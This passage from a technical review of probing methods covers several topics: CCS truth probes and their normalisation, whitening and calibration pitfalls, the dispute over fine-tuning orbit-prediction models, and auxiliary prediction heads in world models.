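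The importance of latent tokens also depends on the task. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut models on two tasks, following links in a graph and arithmetic. Removing the tokens lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task and from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. They also trained a control model that used learned placeholders instead of feeding its representations back in. Patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of latent reasoning, including decodable intermediate results, also appeared in this model.

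Even on the graph task, the tokens could affect the answer. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in the tokens to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Removing the component along these directions left accuracy intact, but strongly amplifying it changed many more answers than amplifying random directions did.

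## Truth probes that depend on a normalisation step

The studies of latent visual tokens left out centring, a step that might have revealed differences between the tokens. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model represents as true, requires centring. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They trained the probe without labels because human labels record what people believe, and the model's internal information may be more accurate.

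### The two terms of the loss

For each yes-or-no question $q_i$, Burns and colleagues write one text that answers "Yes", $x_i^+$, and one that answers "No", $x_i^-$. Exactly one of the two is true. They take the representation of each text's last token, normalise it to get $\tilde\phi(x)$, and fit a linear probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average of

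$$\underbrace{\left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, so the confidence term penalises every pair in which neither probability is close to zero. The probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ is above 0.5.

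The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used labels. Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, with a threshold that balanced "Yes" and "No", and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompts, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

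### What the normalisation removes

A simple model of the representations shows why CCS needs the normalisation. Let

$$\phi(x_i^{\pm}) = m_i \pm a \pm s_i d.$$

Here $m_i$ is what the two texts share and $a$ is the effect of ending in "Yes" instead of "No". The number $s_i$ is +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", so true texts contain $+d$ and false ones $-d$.

Suppose the probe puts a large weight on the direction of $a$ and no weight on any other direction. Then $p(x_i^+)$ is close to 1 and $p(x_i^-)$ is close to 0 for every question, so both terms of the loss are close to zero. But the probe detects only which answer the researcher appended. It predicts "Yes" for every question, which gives 50% accuracy on balanced data.

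Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and the average of the "No" texts from each "No" text. (They also rescale the features, which isn't essential.) If bars denote averages over questions, this leaves

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^{\pm}) = (m_i - \bar m) \pm (s_i - \bar s)\, d,$$

and $a$ has disappeared. Subtracting one common average from both sets would have left it in place. The truth signal survives because the datasets contain equal numbers of each answer, so $\bar s = 0$. If "Yes" were the right answer to every question, $s_i - \bar s$ would always be zero and the normalisation would remove truth along with the appended word. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which itself takes labels.

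### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimise the loss without tracking truth. Let $h$ be any feature that is 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ answers according to $h$. Its consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$ and its confidence term is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$, so it has the lowest possible loss.

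Their second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to sort the questions into any two chosen groups without changing its loss, if the loss uses a symmetrical version of the confidence term. The change replaces both of the probe's probabilities $p$ with $1-p$ on every question where its answer disagrees with the chosen sorting.

The theorems allow $p$ to be any function. A linear probe may be unable to compute $h$ from the representations, and training may not find a probe that does even if one exists, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what real probes learn.

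They tested this with film reviews and the language model Chinchilla-70B. Each review appeared in two prompts, one ending with "positive" as its sentiment and the other with "negative". They added "Banana" to both prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of its 50 random starts gave probes that identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, also identified the added word.

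Both prompts in a pair end with the same word, so a direction that represented only the word would give them the same value, and a consistent probe should not find it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a probe could still find the word if the model also represents combinations of features, such as the XORs that Marks found. "Positive" and "negative" would then differ in one way before "Banana" and in another before "Shed". In the simple model, $a$ becomes $a + w_i b$, where $w_i$ is +1 for one word and −1 for the other. Subtracting the two overall averages removes $a$ but leaves $\pm(w_i b + s_i d)$. If $b$ is longer than $d$, the word is the more prominent feature.

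In a more realistic version, each prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. They may not have found a representation of her beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the prompt's two sentiment words match. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce this effect.

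On one dataset with T5-11B, every unsupervised method performed at chance, while a probe trained with labels solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the information is linearly encoded but not prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find. However, they report the labelled probe's accuracy on its training examples, so the probe may have memorised some of them.

### Normalising within clusters

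Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before fitting the probe. They average the two representations in each pair, group the pairs by clustering these averages, and normalise within each cluster $c$:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^{+}) = \frac{\phi(x_i^{+}) - \mu_c^{+}}{\sigma_c^{+}}, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^{-}) = \frac{\phi(x_i^{-}) - \mu_c^{-}}{\sigma_c^{-}}.$$

Here $\mu_c^+$ and $\sigma_c^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the affirming texts in the cluster, and $\mu_c^-$ and $\sigma_c^-$ are those of the denying texts. If the clusters follow the added word, $w_i$ is constant within each cluster, and subtracting each cluster's means removes $a + w_i b$ entirely.

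The table gives accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B, first with normalisation over the whole dataset and then with normalisation within clusters. The PCA method classifies by the main direction of variation in the pair differences.

| Prompts | CCS | PCA | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a random word | 53 / 77 | 51 / 81 | 94 |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56 / 77 | 68 / 69 | 85 |
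| True or false claims, plain prompt | 66 / 65 | 66 / 66 | 81 |
| True or false claims, answered by a careful professor | 76 / 76 | 79 / 79 | 81 |

Clustering greatly improved CCS when the prompts contained a distraction. It didn't reduce the effect of prompt wording in the last two rows, and Laurito and colleagues say the method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from what the model attributes to a simulated character. They also found a weaker distraction effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion, although most classified sentiment no better than chance.

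The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues think this holds in practice but say it may need more investigation. This is doubtful for film reviews, because both prompts contain the whole review and their average could easily encode its sentiment. If the clusters followed sentiment, $s_i$ would be constant within each cluster, and the normalisation would erase the feature the probe is meant to find.

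Small clusters carry a similar risk, and Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of as few as five pairs. Even if the clusters are unrelated to the right answers, one in 16 clusters of that size will have the same answer throughout and lose its truth signal. The improvement to 77% shows that the clustering did not erase sentiment completely, but some erasure could partly explain why CCS stayed well below the labelled probe.

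### Unsupervised truth probes since then

CCS and its early repairs are now mostly of historical interest. Schouten and Bloem (2025) re-examined CCS in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, using Llama-2-7B, nine datasets and 30 random starts. Average accuracy at the answer token ranged from 54% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another, to 100% on number comparisons. It was 59% on COPA, which tests cause and effect.

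They also trained probes with only one of the two loss terms, on five datasets where CCS worked well. Dropping the consistency term, which was supposed to capture the logic of truth, lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. Dropping the confidence term lowered accuracy to between 60% and 70%. The confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 and 1, which are easiest to reach along directions where the representations vary most. This explains Farquhar and colleagues' earlier observation that CCS tends to agree with PCA.

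Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should look for consistency relative to variance. For a direction $n$ and centred representations $x_i^{\pm}$, one of their measures is

$$\lambda(n) = \frac{\sum_i (n^\top x_i^+ + n^\top x_i^-)^2}{\sum_i \left[(n^\top x_i^+)^2 + (n^\top x_i^-)^2\right]}.$$

The ratio is 0 if the two texts in every pair have opposite values, about 1 if their values are unrelated and 2 if they are the same. The direction that minimises it can be computed exactly, so random starts no longer matter. Minimising the ratio amounts to whitening the representations first, which removes the preference for high-variance directions. Accuracy was about the same as for CCS, and was still only 52% on COPA.

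A closely related measure, which uses a difference instead of a ratio, showed what had gone wrong on COPA. The direction that scored best tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second-best predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. The search had probably found a truth direction, but identifying which of the two it was would have required labels.

Newer label-free methods do better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares CCS with its own algorithm, ICM. ICM scored 77% to CCS's 67% on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, 91% to 63% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 68% to 53% on Alpaca, even though the CCS scores came from its best layer and the better of its two directions. Some researchers still build on CCS, as in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

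### Scaling vectors to unit length

Labels specify which feature a probe is trained to find, but calibration can still change the probe's score. Centring, standardisation and whitening with fixed statistics are reversible as long as every direction has some variance, so they destroy no information. CCS's normalisation does lose information, because the vector it subtracts depends on the appended answer. Two texts whose representations differ only by that answer's contribution have identical representations after normalisation.

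Scaling vectors to unit length isn't reversible. If one class has the vector $u$ and the other has $2u$, scaling makes them identical, and a probe can no longer tell the classes apart.

In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) tested how much information real vectors store in their norm, or length. They made each sentence vector by averaging its word vectors, which came from either GloVe (one fixed vector per word) or BERT. They then replaced each sentence vector with a random one of the same norm, so that only the norm could help the probe. The table shows the probe's AUROC.

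| Vectors and task | Original | Only the norm kept | Only the direction kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, sentence length | 0.948 | 0.548 | 0.938 | 0.500 |
| BERT, whether two neighbouring words were swapped | 0.938 | 0.556 | 0.937 | 0.497 |

The norm carries information that cosine similarity discards. But the direction alone worked almost as well as the whole vector, so scaling the vectors to unit length would have made these probes only slightly worse.

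Scaling also doesn't remove everything that correlates with the norm. The sum of the absolute values of GloVe's coordinates correlated with sentence length at −0.73 before scaling and −0.70 after. For vectors of unit length, this sum measures how evenly the vector is spread over its coordinates, which can still depend on the sentence. In BERT, the sum's correlation with swapped words strengthened from −0.39 to −0.44 after scaling.

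### Whitening and dominant features

Whitening can change which of two correlated features a supervised probe uses. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along the $k$-th principal direction, and $v_k$ the probe's weight on that direction after it has been rescaled to unit variance. The usual penalty on the original weights is then

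$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Under an L2 penalty on the probe's weights, a direction with a hundredth of the variance incurs a hundred times the penalty for the same contribution to the output. The probe will therefore rely on a background feature that has high variance and usually agrees with the label. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the same contribution incurs the same penalty in each.

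In their simulation, a spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is five times as large as the real one. Their theorem applies when there are many examples and even more noise features. With the simulation's settings, the theorem implies that the whitened probe puts a weight of about 0.97 on the real feature. The spurious feature's effective weight is about 0.02, however large its scale.

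They then tested whitening on three benchmarks, measuring accuracy on the group where the probe did worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. On Waterbirds, whitening improved worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. It also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the probe identifies hair colour and gender is the spurious feature. The difference was not significant on MultiNLI, where the probe classifies how two sentences relate and may rely on negation words.

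Whitening helps only if the unwanted feature is a dominant one, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words are not. Their account also does not explain why standardisation did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing, as the Waterbirds figures imply, even though it too reduced the probe's reliance on high-variance directions. When there are few examples per dimension, whitening inflates directions that contain little but noise, so Holstege and colleagues shrink the estimated differences in variance before whitening.

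### Dominant directions in tests of linear structure

High-variance directions can also distort tests of whether a representation is built from separate parts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) test whether a picture's representation is approximately a sum of one vector per concept, such as one for shape and one for colour. They measure how well this sum predicts the representation, using $R^2$.

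Suppose shape fully determines a coordinate with variance 99, while a second coordinate with variance 1 is noise. The score is 0.99, although the representation contains nothing about colour. After whitening, both coordinates count equally and the score is 0.5. Whitening lowered the score from 0.991 to 0.564 in a similar example by Uselis and colleagues, and from 0.813 to 0.509 in another where noise hid part of the structure. A representation that is exactly a sum of such vectors scores 1 with or without whitening. For pretrained image models, they found whitened scores of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

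The reverse-predictivity measure of Kutluozen and colleagues is supposed to capture how much of the original variance the properties account for. Whitening would be a mistake here because it gives every direction the same variance, which removes the quantity being measured.

### Calibration statistics from training data only

Calibration statistics should come only from the training examples. If held-out examples contribute to them, the test can show a false signal or miss a real one.

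The first error is easy to produce when the calibration uses labels. Suppose the representations are pure noise with $d$ dimensions. A researcher takes all $n$ examples, including the held-out ones, and realigns the space so that its first axis runs through the averages of the two classes. Each held-out example has pulled its own class's average slightly towards itself. A probe on the first axis therefore classifies held-out examples with an accuracy of about

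$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{d/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, this is 98%. With averages from the training examples alone, it is 50%.

Whitening without labels can cause the opposite error, making even a perfectly decodable property appear to be missing. Suppose the researcher whitens all 1,000 examples together, without shrinkage, before splitting them. An identity in the proof by Holstege and colleagues implies that when there are more dimensions than examples, any two different examples then have the same dot product. A linear probe with a penalty on its weights scores a new example by a weighted sum of its dot products with the training examples, plus a constant, so it gives every held-out example the same score.

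CCS also breaks the rule, though in a milder way. Laurito and colleagues report that Burns and colleagues normalised the test set as well, apparently with its own averages. Laurito and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable. This uses no labels, but it makes the probe's answer to each question depend on the other questions in the test set. If the test set contains only one question, subtracting the averages leaves two zero vectors, so the probe's output is the same whatever the question is.

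Balanced test sets hide this problem. In the simple model above, suppose that the difference between a question's "Yes" and "No" representations, measured along $d$, also contains noise with a standard deviation equal to the length of $d$. On a balanced test set, the correct direction gives 98% accuracy. If "Yes" is the correct answer to 90% of the questions, normalising with the test set's own averages shifts the threshold towards the "Yes" cases, and accuracy drops to 69%. Normalising with stored averages from balanced training data would keep accuracy at 98%.

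## Physics models altered by the fine-tuning meant to test them

Fine-tuning continues a network's training on a new task, so it changes the network itself, whereas centring and whitening change only the vectors that a probe receives. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to test whether a model that predicts planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics, and concluded that it had not. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) objected that the fine-tuning had destroyed the knowledge it was meant to measure.

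### Learning from a few examples

Kepler could predict where a planet would go because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force, which also let him solve problems that Kepler's rules could not. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer could likewise go from predicting orbits to learning the force behind them. They trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

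They didn't use an ordinary probe because it can't show which of several decodable descriptions the model uses, and because its score depends on the choice of labels, as with "black" and "mine" in Othello-GPT. Instead, they looked at how the model extrapolates from small datasets. No learning method beats all others on every possible task, so one that generalises well from little data must favour some functions over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses.

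The inductive bias probe tests for this preference. Vafa and colleagues picked a random linear function of the state, labelled 100 examples with it, fine-tuned a copy of the model on them and recorded its predictions for new inputs. They did this for 100 such datasets. For each pair of inputs, they then computed

$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\mathbb{E}_D\left[(m_D(x_i) - m_D(x_j))^2\right],$$

where $m_D$ is the model after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. A value near zero means that the model treats the two inputs alike whatever the task. A reference predictor with access to the true state shows what the value should be. The orbit model did badly: it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

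They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force vector at 1% of the points, at most about 80 labels, and the predictions elsewhere were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from about 9,000 systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits, on five samples of the predictions. None of the formulas resembled Newton's $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, and one was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they used predictions from a nearest-neighbour predictor that received the true state, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law all five times.

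Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But the five samples were random draws from one test set, and a single fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The formulas more likely differ because none fits well.

The nearest-neighbour predictor also had an advantage because it received each planet's mass directly. The transformer couldn't infer the mass from positions, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the transformer two labelled points from every test system. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals the masses. This transformer failed too, with a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$, so missing information about mass is probably not the main reason for the failures.

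Vafa and colleagues' Othello results show that the inductive bias probe can disagree with other measures. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned each model on some move sequences, and scored two things from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect): whether the model gave the same answer for sequences that lead to the same board, and whether it gave different answers for different boards. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. Yet training on Othello also raised accuracy on a new task, judging which player had more discs, from 75% to 96%. A low score on the inductive bias probe therefore doesn't mean that a model is poor at learning tasks that depend on the state.

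### A fixed readout and its error bound

Internò and colleagues freeze the model and fit one linear probe to its activations, with the same weights at every time step. They test the probe on simulations whose parameters lie outside the training range. They support this choice with a bound on the probe's error.

Let $x_t$ be the physical state, $s_t = \Phi(x_t)$ the quantity of interest and $h_t$ the representation. The bound assumes that the model predicts the next state by adding an update to the current one, $\hat{x}_{t+1} = x_t + g(h_t)$, and that $g(0) = 0$. Then, for some linear probe $W$,

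$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W h_t - \Delta s_t\|^2 \le C_1\,\epsilon + C_2\,K_\Phi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + O(\Delta t^4).$$

The error $\epsilon$ is the model's mean squared error in predicting the next state. If the predicted update is wrong, so is any change in $s$ computed from it. The curvature $K_\Phi$ limits how quickly the gradient of $\Phi$ can change between states, which matters because a fixed probe can only use the average gradient. It is zero for a linear quantity such as momentum. The last term covers what a first-order approximation misses within one time step, and it shrinks quickly as the steps get shorter.

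The proof replaces both the physics and the model with linear approximations. Over a short step, $\Delta s_t \approx \nabla\Phi(x_t)^\top \Delta x_t$. Near zero, $g(h_t) \approx J h_t$, where $J$ is the derivative of $g$ at zero. Multiplying $J$ by the average gradient of $\Phi$ gives the probe.

This argument has a gap. A small $\epsilon$ guarantees that $g(h_t)$ is close to the true update, but the proof needs $J h_t$ to be close to it. If $g(h) = h^3$, then $J = 0$, and the proof's probe outputs zero even when the model predicts perfectly. The bound therefore also requires $g$ to be nearly linear, which is close to assuming that the update is linearly decodable.

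The orbit model doesn't fit the assumptions well either. It assigns probabilities to bins instead of adding an update to the current coordinates. Gravitational force also curves sharply as a function of distance near the star. The second derivative of $1/r^2$ is $6/r^4$, so halving the distance makes this derivative 16 times as large.

The bound is only an upper limit on probe error, so it does not imply that a probe must fail on a model that predicts badly, although Internò and colleagues read it that way. Their results also do not show a tight link between prediction error and probe error. On simulations of a red supergiant star, two networks with prediction errors of 0.04 and 0.05 had probe errors above 90%, while a third, with a prediction error of 0.09, had a probe error of 26%.

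### Opposite effects on orbits and supernovae

Internò and colleagues compared their frozen probe with full fine-tuning on orbits and three fluid simulations. The table gives the average percentage error outside the training range. For the gas layer and the red supergiant, the frozen probe's errors are from the best-predicting network.

| System and target | Linear probe on frozen model | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe on raw inputs |
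|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary orbits, force | 24.5 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Turbulent gas layer, energy | 36.9 | 41.2 | 58.5 |
| Red supergiant, energy | 18.2 | 21.1 | 88.2 |
| Supernova, energy | 140.4 | 18.3 | 142.1 |

On orbits, the frozen probe's predictions correlated with the true forces at 0.91. After fine-tuning, the model's predictions correlated with them at 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.35. For Jupiter the correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

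To find out what had changed, they compared each layer before and after fine-tuning by linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $H$ and $H'$ are the centred activations for the same inputs, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|H'^\top H\|_F^2}{\|H^\top H\|_F\,\|H'^\top H'\|_F}.$$

This similarity measure is 1 when the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It stayed near 1 in the early layers and fell below 0.2 in the deep ones, where the weights had also changed most. Among the neurons that changed most, the highest single-neuron correlation with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, but the highest correlation with its mass did not fall.

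Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erased speed and distance, and that the model could no longer express an inverse-square law. The low CKA shows that the deep layers changed a great deal, but a drop of 0.15 in the best single neuron is much less than erasure. Other neurons, or combinations of them, may still hold both quantities. Training a new linear probe on the fine-tuned activations would test this more directly.

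They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the mass of the Sun. That may explain the failure on our own solar system, but it can't explain the result of the larger force test by Vafa and colleagues, where the stars' masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's.

The replication also favoured the frozen probe in several ways. Internò and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues found best and twice the highest they tried. A higher rate can do more damage to existing weights. Internò and colleagues also list 10,000 trajectories for fitting probes, so the frozen probe may have learned from far more varied data than the fine-tuned model did. They chose which layer to probe by its score on the same 50 test sets used for the final result. The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 is too large to dismiss, but these choices may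 have contributed to it along with the updating of the weights.

The supernova simulation gave the opposite result. None of the networks predicted the explosion well, and a linear probe on their frozen activations had a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the error from 140% to 18%, though with a standard deviation as large as the error. Fine-tuning used the original inputs and could adjust thousands of filters, so the network could learn from the labels how to compute energy. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned score might have wrongly concluded that the original network had already learned this.

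The same fine-tuning procedure made a quantity that was readable from the orbit model seem absent, and made one that was not readable from the supernova model seem present. It made little difference on the other two simulations. Fine-tuning a randomly initialized network on the same labels would help with both errors, because it shows how much of the score the labels alone can produce. Vafa and colleagues included such networks for Othello and a simpler navigation task, but not for orbits.

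### What the frozen probe leaves open

The frozen probe needs the same control. Internò and colleagues compared it with a linear probe on raw inputs but not with a probe on a random network. Force is not a linear function of position, so the frozen probe could outperform one on raw coordinates even if the network supplied only random nonlinear features. In October, Kutluozen and colleagues, including Internò and David Klindt, who both co-wrote the February paper, showed that such features can support accurate linear readouts. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) reports that an untrained convolutional network makes many statistics of a fluid flow linearly decodable.

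The raw-input control was also weak in the gas layer. The target there is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the inputs. A probe that multiplied every pressure value by 1.5 would recover the current energy exactly and miss only its change over one step. The probe on the network's activations shared its weights across the grid in this way, but the raw-input probe had to learn a separate weight for each of the 65,536 input values from a few simulations. Its poor score is therefore weak evidence about whether the network had discovered the energy law, even though symbolic regression on the frozen probe gave $E \approx 1.48P$.

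The formula for gravity is even less convincing. The best candidate from the frozen probe contained a $0.1/r^2$ term, but also a sine term that Internò and colleagues call residual noise. In a simpler candidate, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows with distance.

There is also a reason to expect a force readout from any accurate orbit predictor. A planet's acceleration, which is the force per unit of its mass, follows from three successive positions:

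$$a_t \approx \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Because this is a weighted sum, a linear probe can recover the acceleration from any representation that linearly encodes the last two positions and the predicted next one, whether the model made its prediction from a force or by continuing an ellipse. Rounding limits how well this works for the model of Vafa and colleagues. At weekly intervals, the numerator for Earth is about 0.0145 astronomical units, barely more than the bin width of 0.0143, so an accurate readout would have to draw on many positions.

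In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that probes can recover force fairly well from a model even when they recover ellipses better. They trained transformers on unrounded coordinates and varied how many past positions the models could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 and the shape and orientation of the ellipse with about 0.998. With only two, the $R^2$ was 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The frozen probe on the orbit model had a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to at most 83% of the variance in force, so its result is compatible with a model that mostly fits ellipses.

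Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the model that Vafa and colleagues had released. Before training, a transformer has no information about which bins are close together in space. After training, a linear probe on the bins' vectors recovered their coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. That could make distance, and therefore force, hard to learn from a few labels, even if fine-tuning did no damage.

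### Two questions about one model

The frozen probe tests whether force is linearly decodable from what the model computes, while the inductive bias probe tests what the model generalises from when it learns something new. Both teams can be right, because the orbit model may make force decodable without using the Newtonian state as its starting point for new tasks. Internò and colleagues measured only force predictions and did not repeat the comparison over 100 small datasets, so they have not refuted that part of the original result. Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original objection to probes, that a model may use only some of what is decodable from it, applies here.

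They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a predictor, so its inductive bias depends on the update rule as well as on the pretrained weights. Updating all 109 million weights is one such procedure, and fitting a linear head to frozen activations is another. Comparing the two on the same 100 datasets, with the same labels, could settle more of the dispute. If the frozen head extrapolated by Newtonian state and full fine-tuning did not, the update rule would be the cause of the failure. If both failed, the case against the pretrained representation would be much stronger. Neither team reports this experiment.

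Researchers still use fine-tuning to test orbit models, but they interpret the results more narrowly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) update the whole model on 25 force labels per orbit and treat the result as a measure of how well it learns force from limited labels. They test long-range forecasts separately, without adapting the model, and find that better readouts of physical quantities do not necessarily lead to better forecasts.

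## Prediction heads trained together with the model

Unlike fine-tuning, an auxiliary head changes a network throughout its main training. Engineers add the head's loss to the main one,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}(h, y),$$

where $h$ is the representation, $y$ the head's target and $w$ a weight. Suppose that the head predicts $v^\top h$ and its loss is the squared error. The gradient that reaches the representation is then

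$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}}{\partial h} = 2\,(v^\top h - y)\,v.$$

Training therefore moves the representation $h$ along the head's direction $v$ until its projection onto $v$ matches the target. A probe fitted later may find the property only because training with the head added it. If engineers block the head's gradient from reaching the encoder, the head doesn't affect $h$ and is an ordinary probe.

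Heads trained with the model are easy to confuse with probes. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a robotics system, calls some of its heads "linear probes" although all their gradients flow into the main network. The accuracy of such heads can't show what the network would have represented without them.

### One direction for each independent target

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured how much information a prediction head adds to a representation. The main experiments used a world model in the style of the reinforcement-learning system DreamerV3. A world model is a network that learns to predict how its environment changes. Four slowly varying quantities and a much more conspicuous distractor determined each image. The four quantities could be recovered linearly from the images with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so if a probe couldn't find them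 in the trained model, it wasn't because the images lacked that information.

The *supervision rank* of a target is the number of independent combinations of the quantities that it contains. If $L$ is the vector of the four quantities and the head predicts $Y = U^\top L$, the rank is

$$r_{\text{sup}} = \operatorname{rank}(\operatorname{Cov}(Y)) = \operatorname{rank}(U^\top \Sigma_L U),$$

where $\Sigma_L$ is the covariance matrix of $L$. Counting the head's outputs can overstate it. For example, a head that predicts $L_1$, $2L_1$ and $L_1 + L_2$ has three outputs but a rank of two.

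Vakalis raised the target's rank from one to four and fitted a separate ridge probe for each direction to the frozen states. A direction counted as installed if its probe did clearly better than on models trained with no head or with shuffled targets. The number of installed directions matched the rank in all four cases. Giving a rank-one target more weight did not install a second direction. The counts were the same when the supervision came through the model's value head, which normally predicts future reward, although at rank two the result was clear only in the average of three runs, not in each run.

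In a related comparison, the $R^2$ for all four quantities together (which Vakalis calls the "full closure") was 0.10 with a head that predicted a single scalar and 0.765 with a head that predicted all four. Most of this gap follows from the number of directions. If the quantities are independent and have equal variance, perfect recovery of one direction gives a full-closure $R^2$ of 0.25. The combination that the scalar head predicted had an $R^2$ of 0.487, which contributes about 0.12 to the full-closure value. The two heads also differed in form and in how they encoded the target, so the sweep from one to four is better evidence for the effect of rank.

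The ceiling exists because the covariance between the target and a representation $z$ is $U^\top \operatorname{Cov}(L, z)$, whose rank is at most $r_{\text{sup}}$. A linear head can therefore train the encoder to represent at most that many directions. Other parts of the loss can still make it represent more. When every observation showed the four quantities directly, the model represented all four without any reward or value head.

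How much a prediction head contributes to a representation depends on the task. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer a hidden counter that wraps around after $k$ steps, then used a separate probe to measure how well each agent's representation tracked the counter's state. For $k$ of 2 or 3, training on reward alone produced most of the probe's improvement over guessing that training with a state-predicting head produced. For $k = 11$, it produced about a third. Measuring how much of a probe's score is due to the head requires a run without it.

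### Side paths into a head

A DreamerV3-style model has two states, a recurrent state $h$ that carries memory forward and a stochastic state $z$ that the model samples at each step. When Vakalis let the head read both, the head predicted its target from $h$, while $z$ held the distractor instead of the four quantities. This can happen because the head can set its weights on $z$ to zero if $h$ already supplies the answer. By the gradient formula, $z$ then gets no direct gradient from the head. The head's low loss shows that the two states together contain the target, but not that each does.

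Vakalis therefore restricted the head to $z$ and probed $z$ and $h$ separately. With this restriction, the full-closure $R^2$ in $z$ rose from 0.547 to 0.877 as the head's weight increased.

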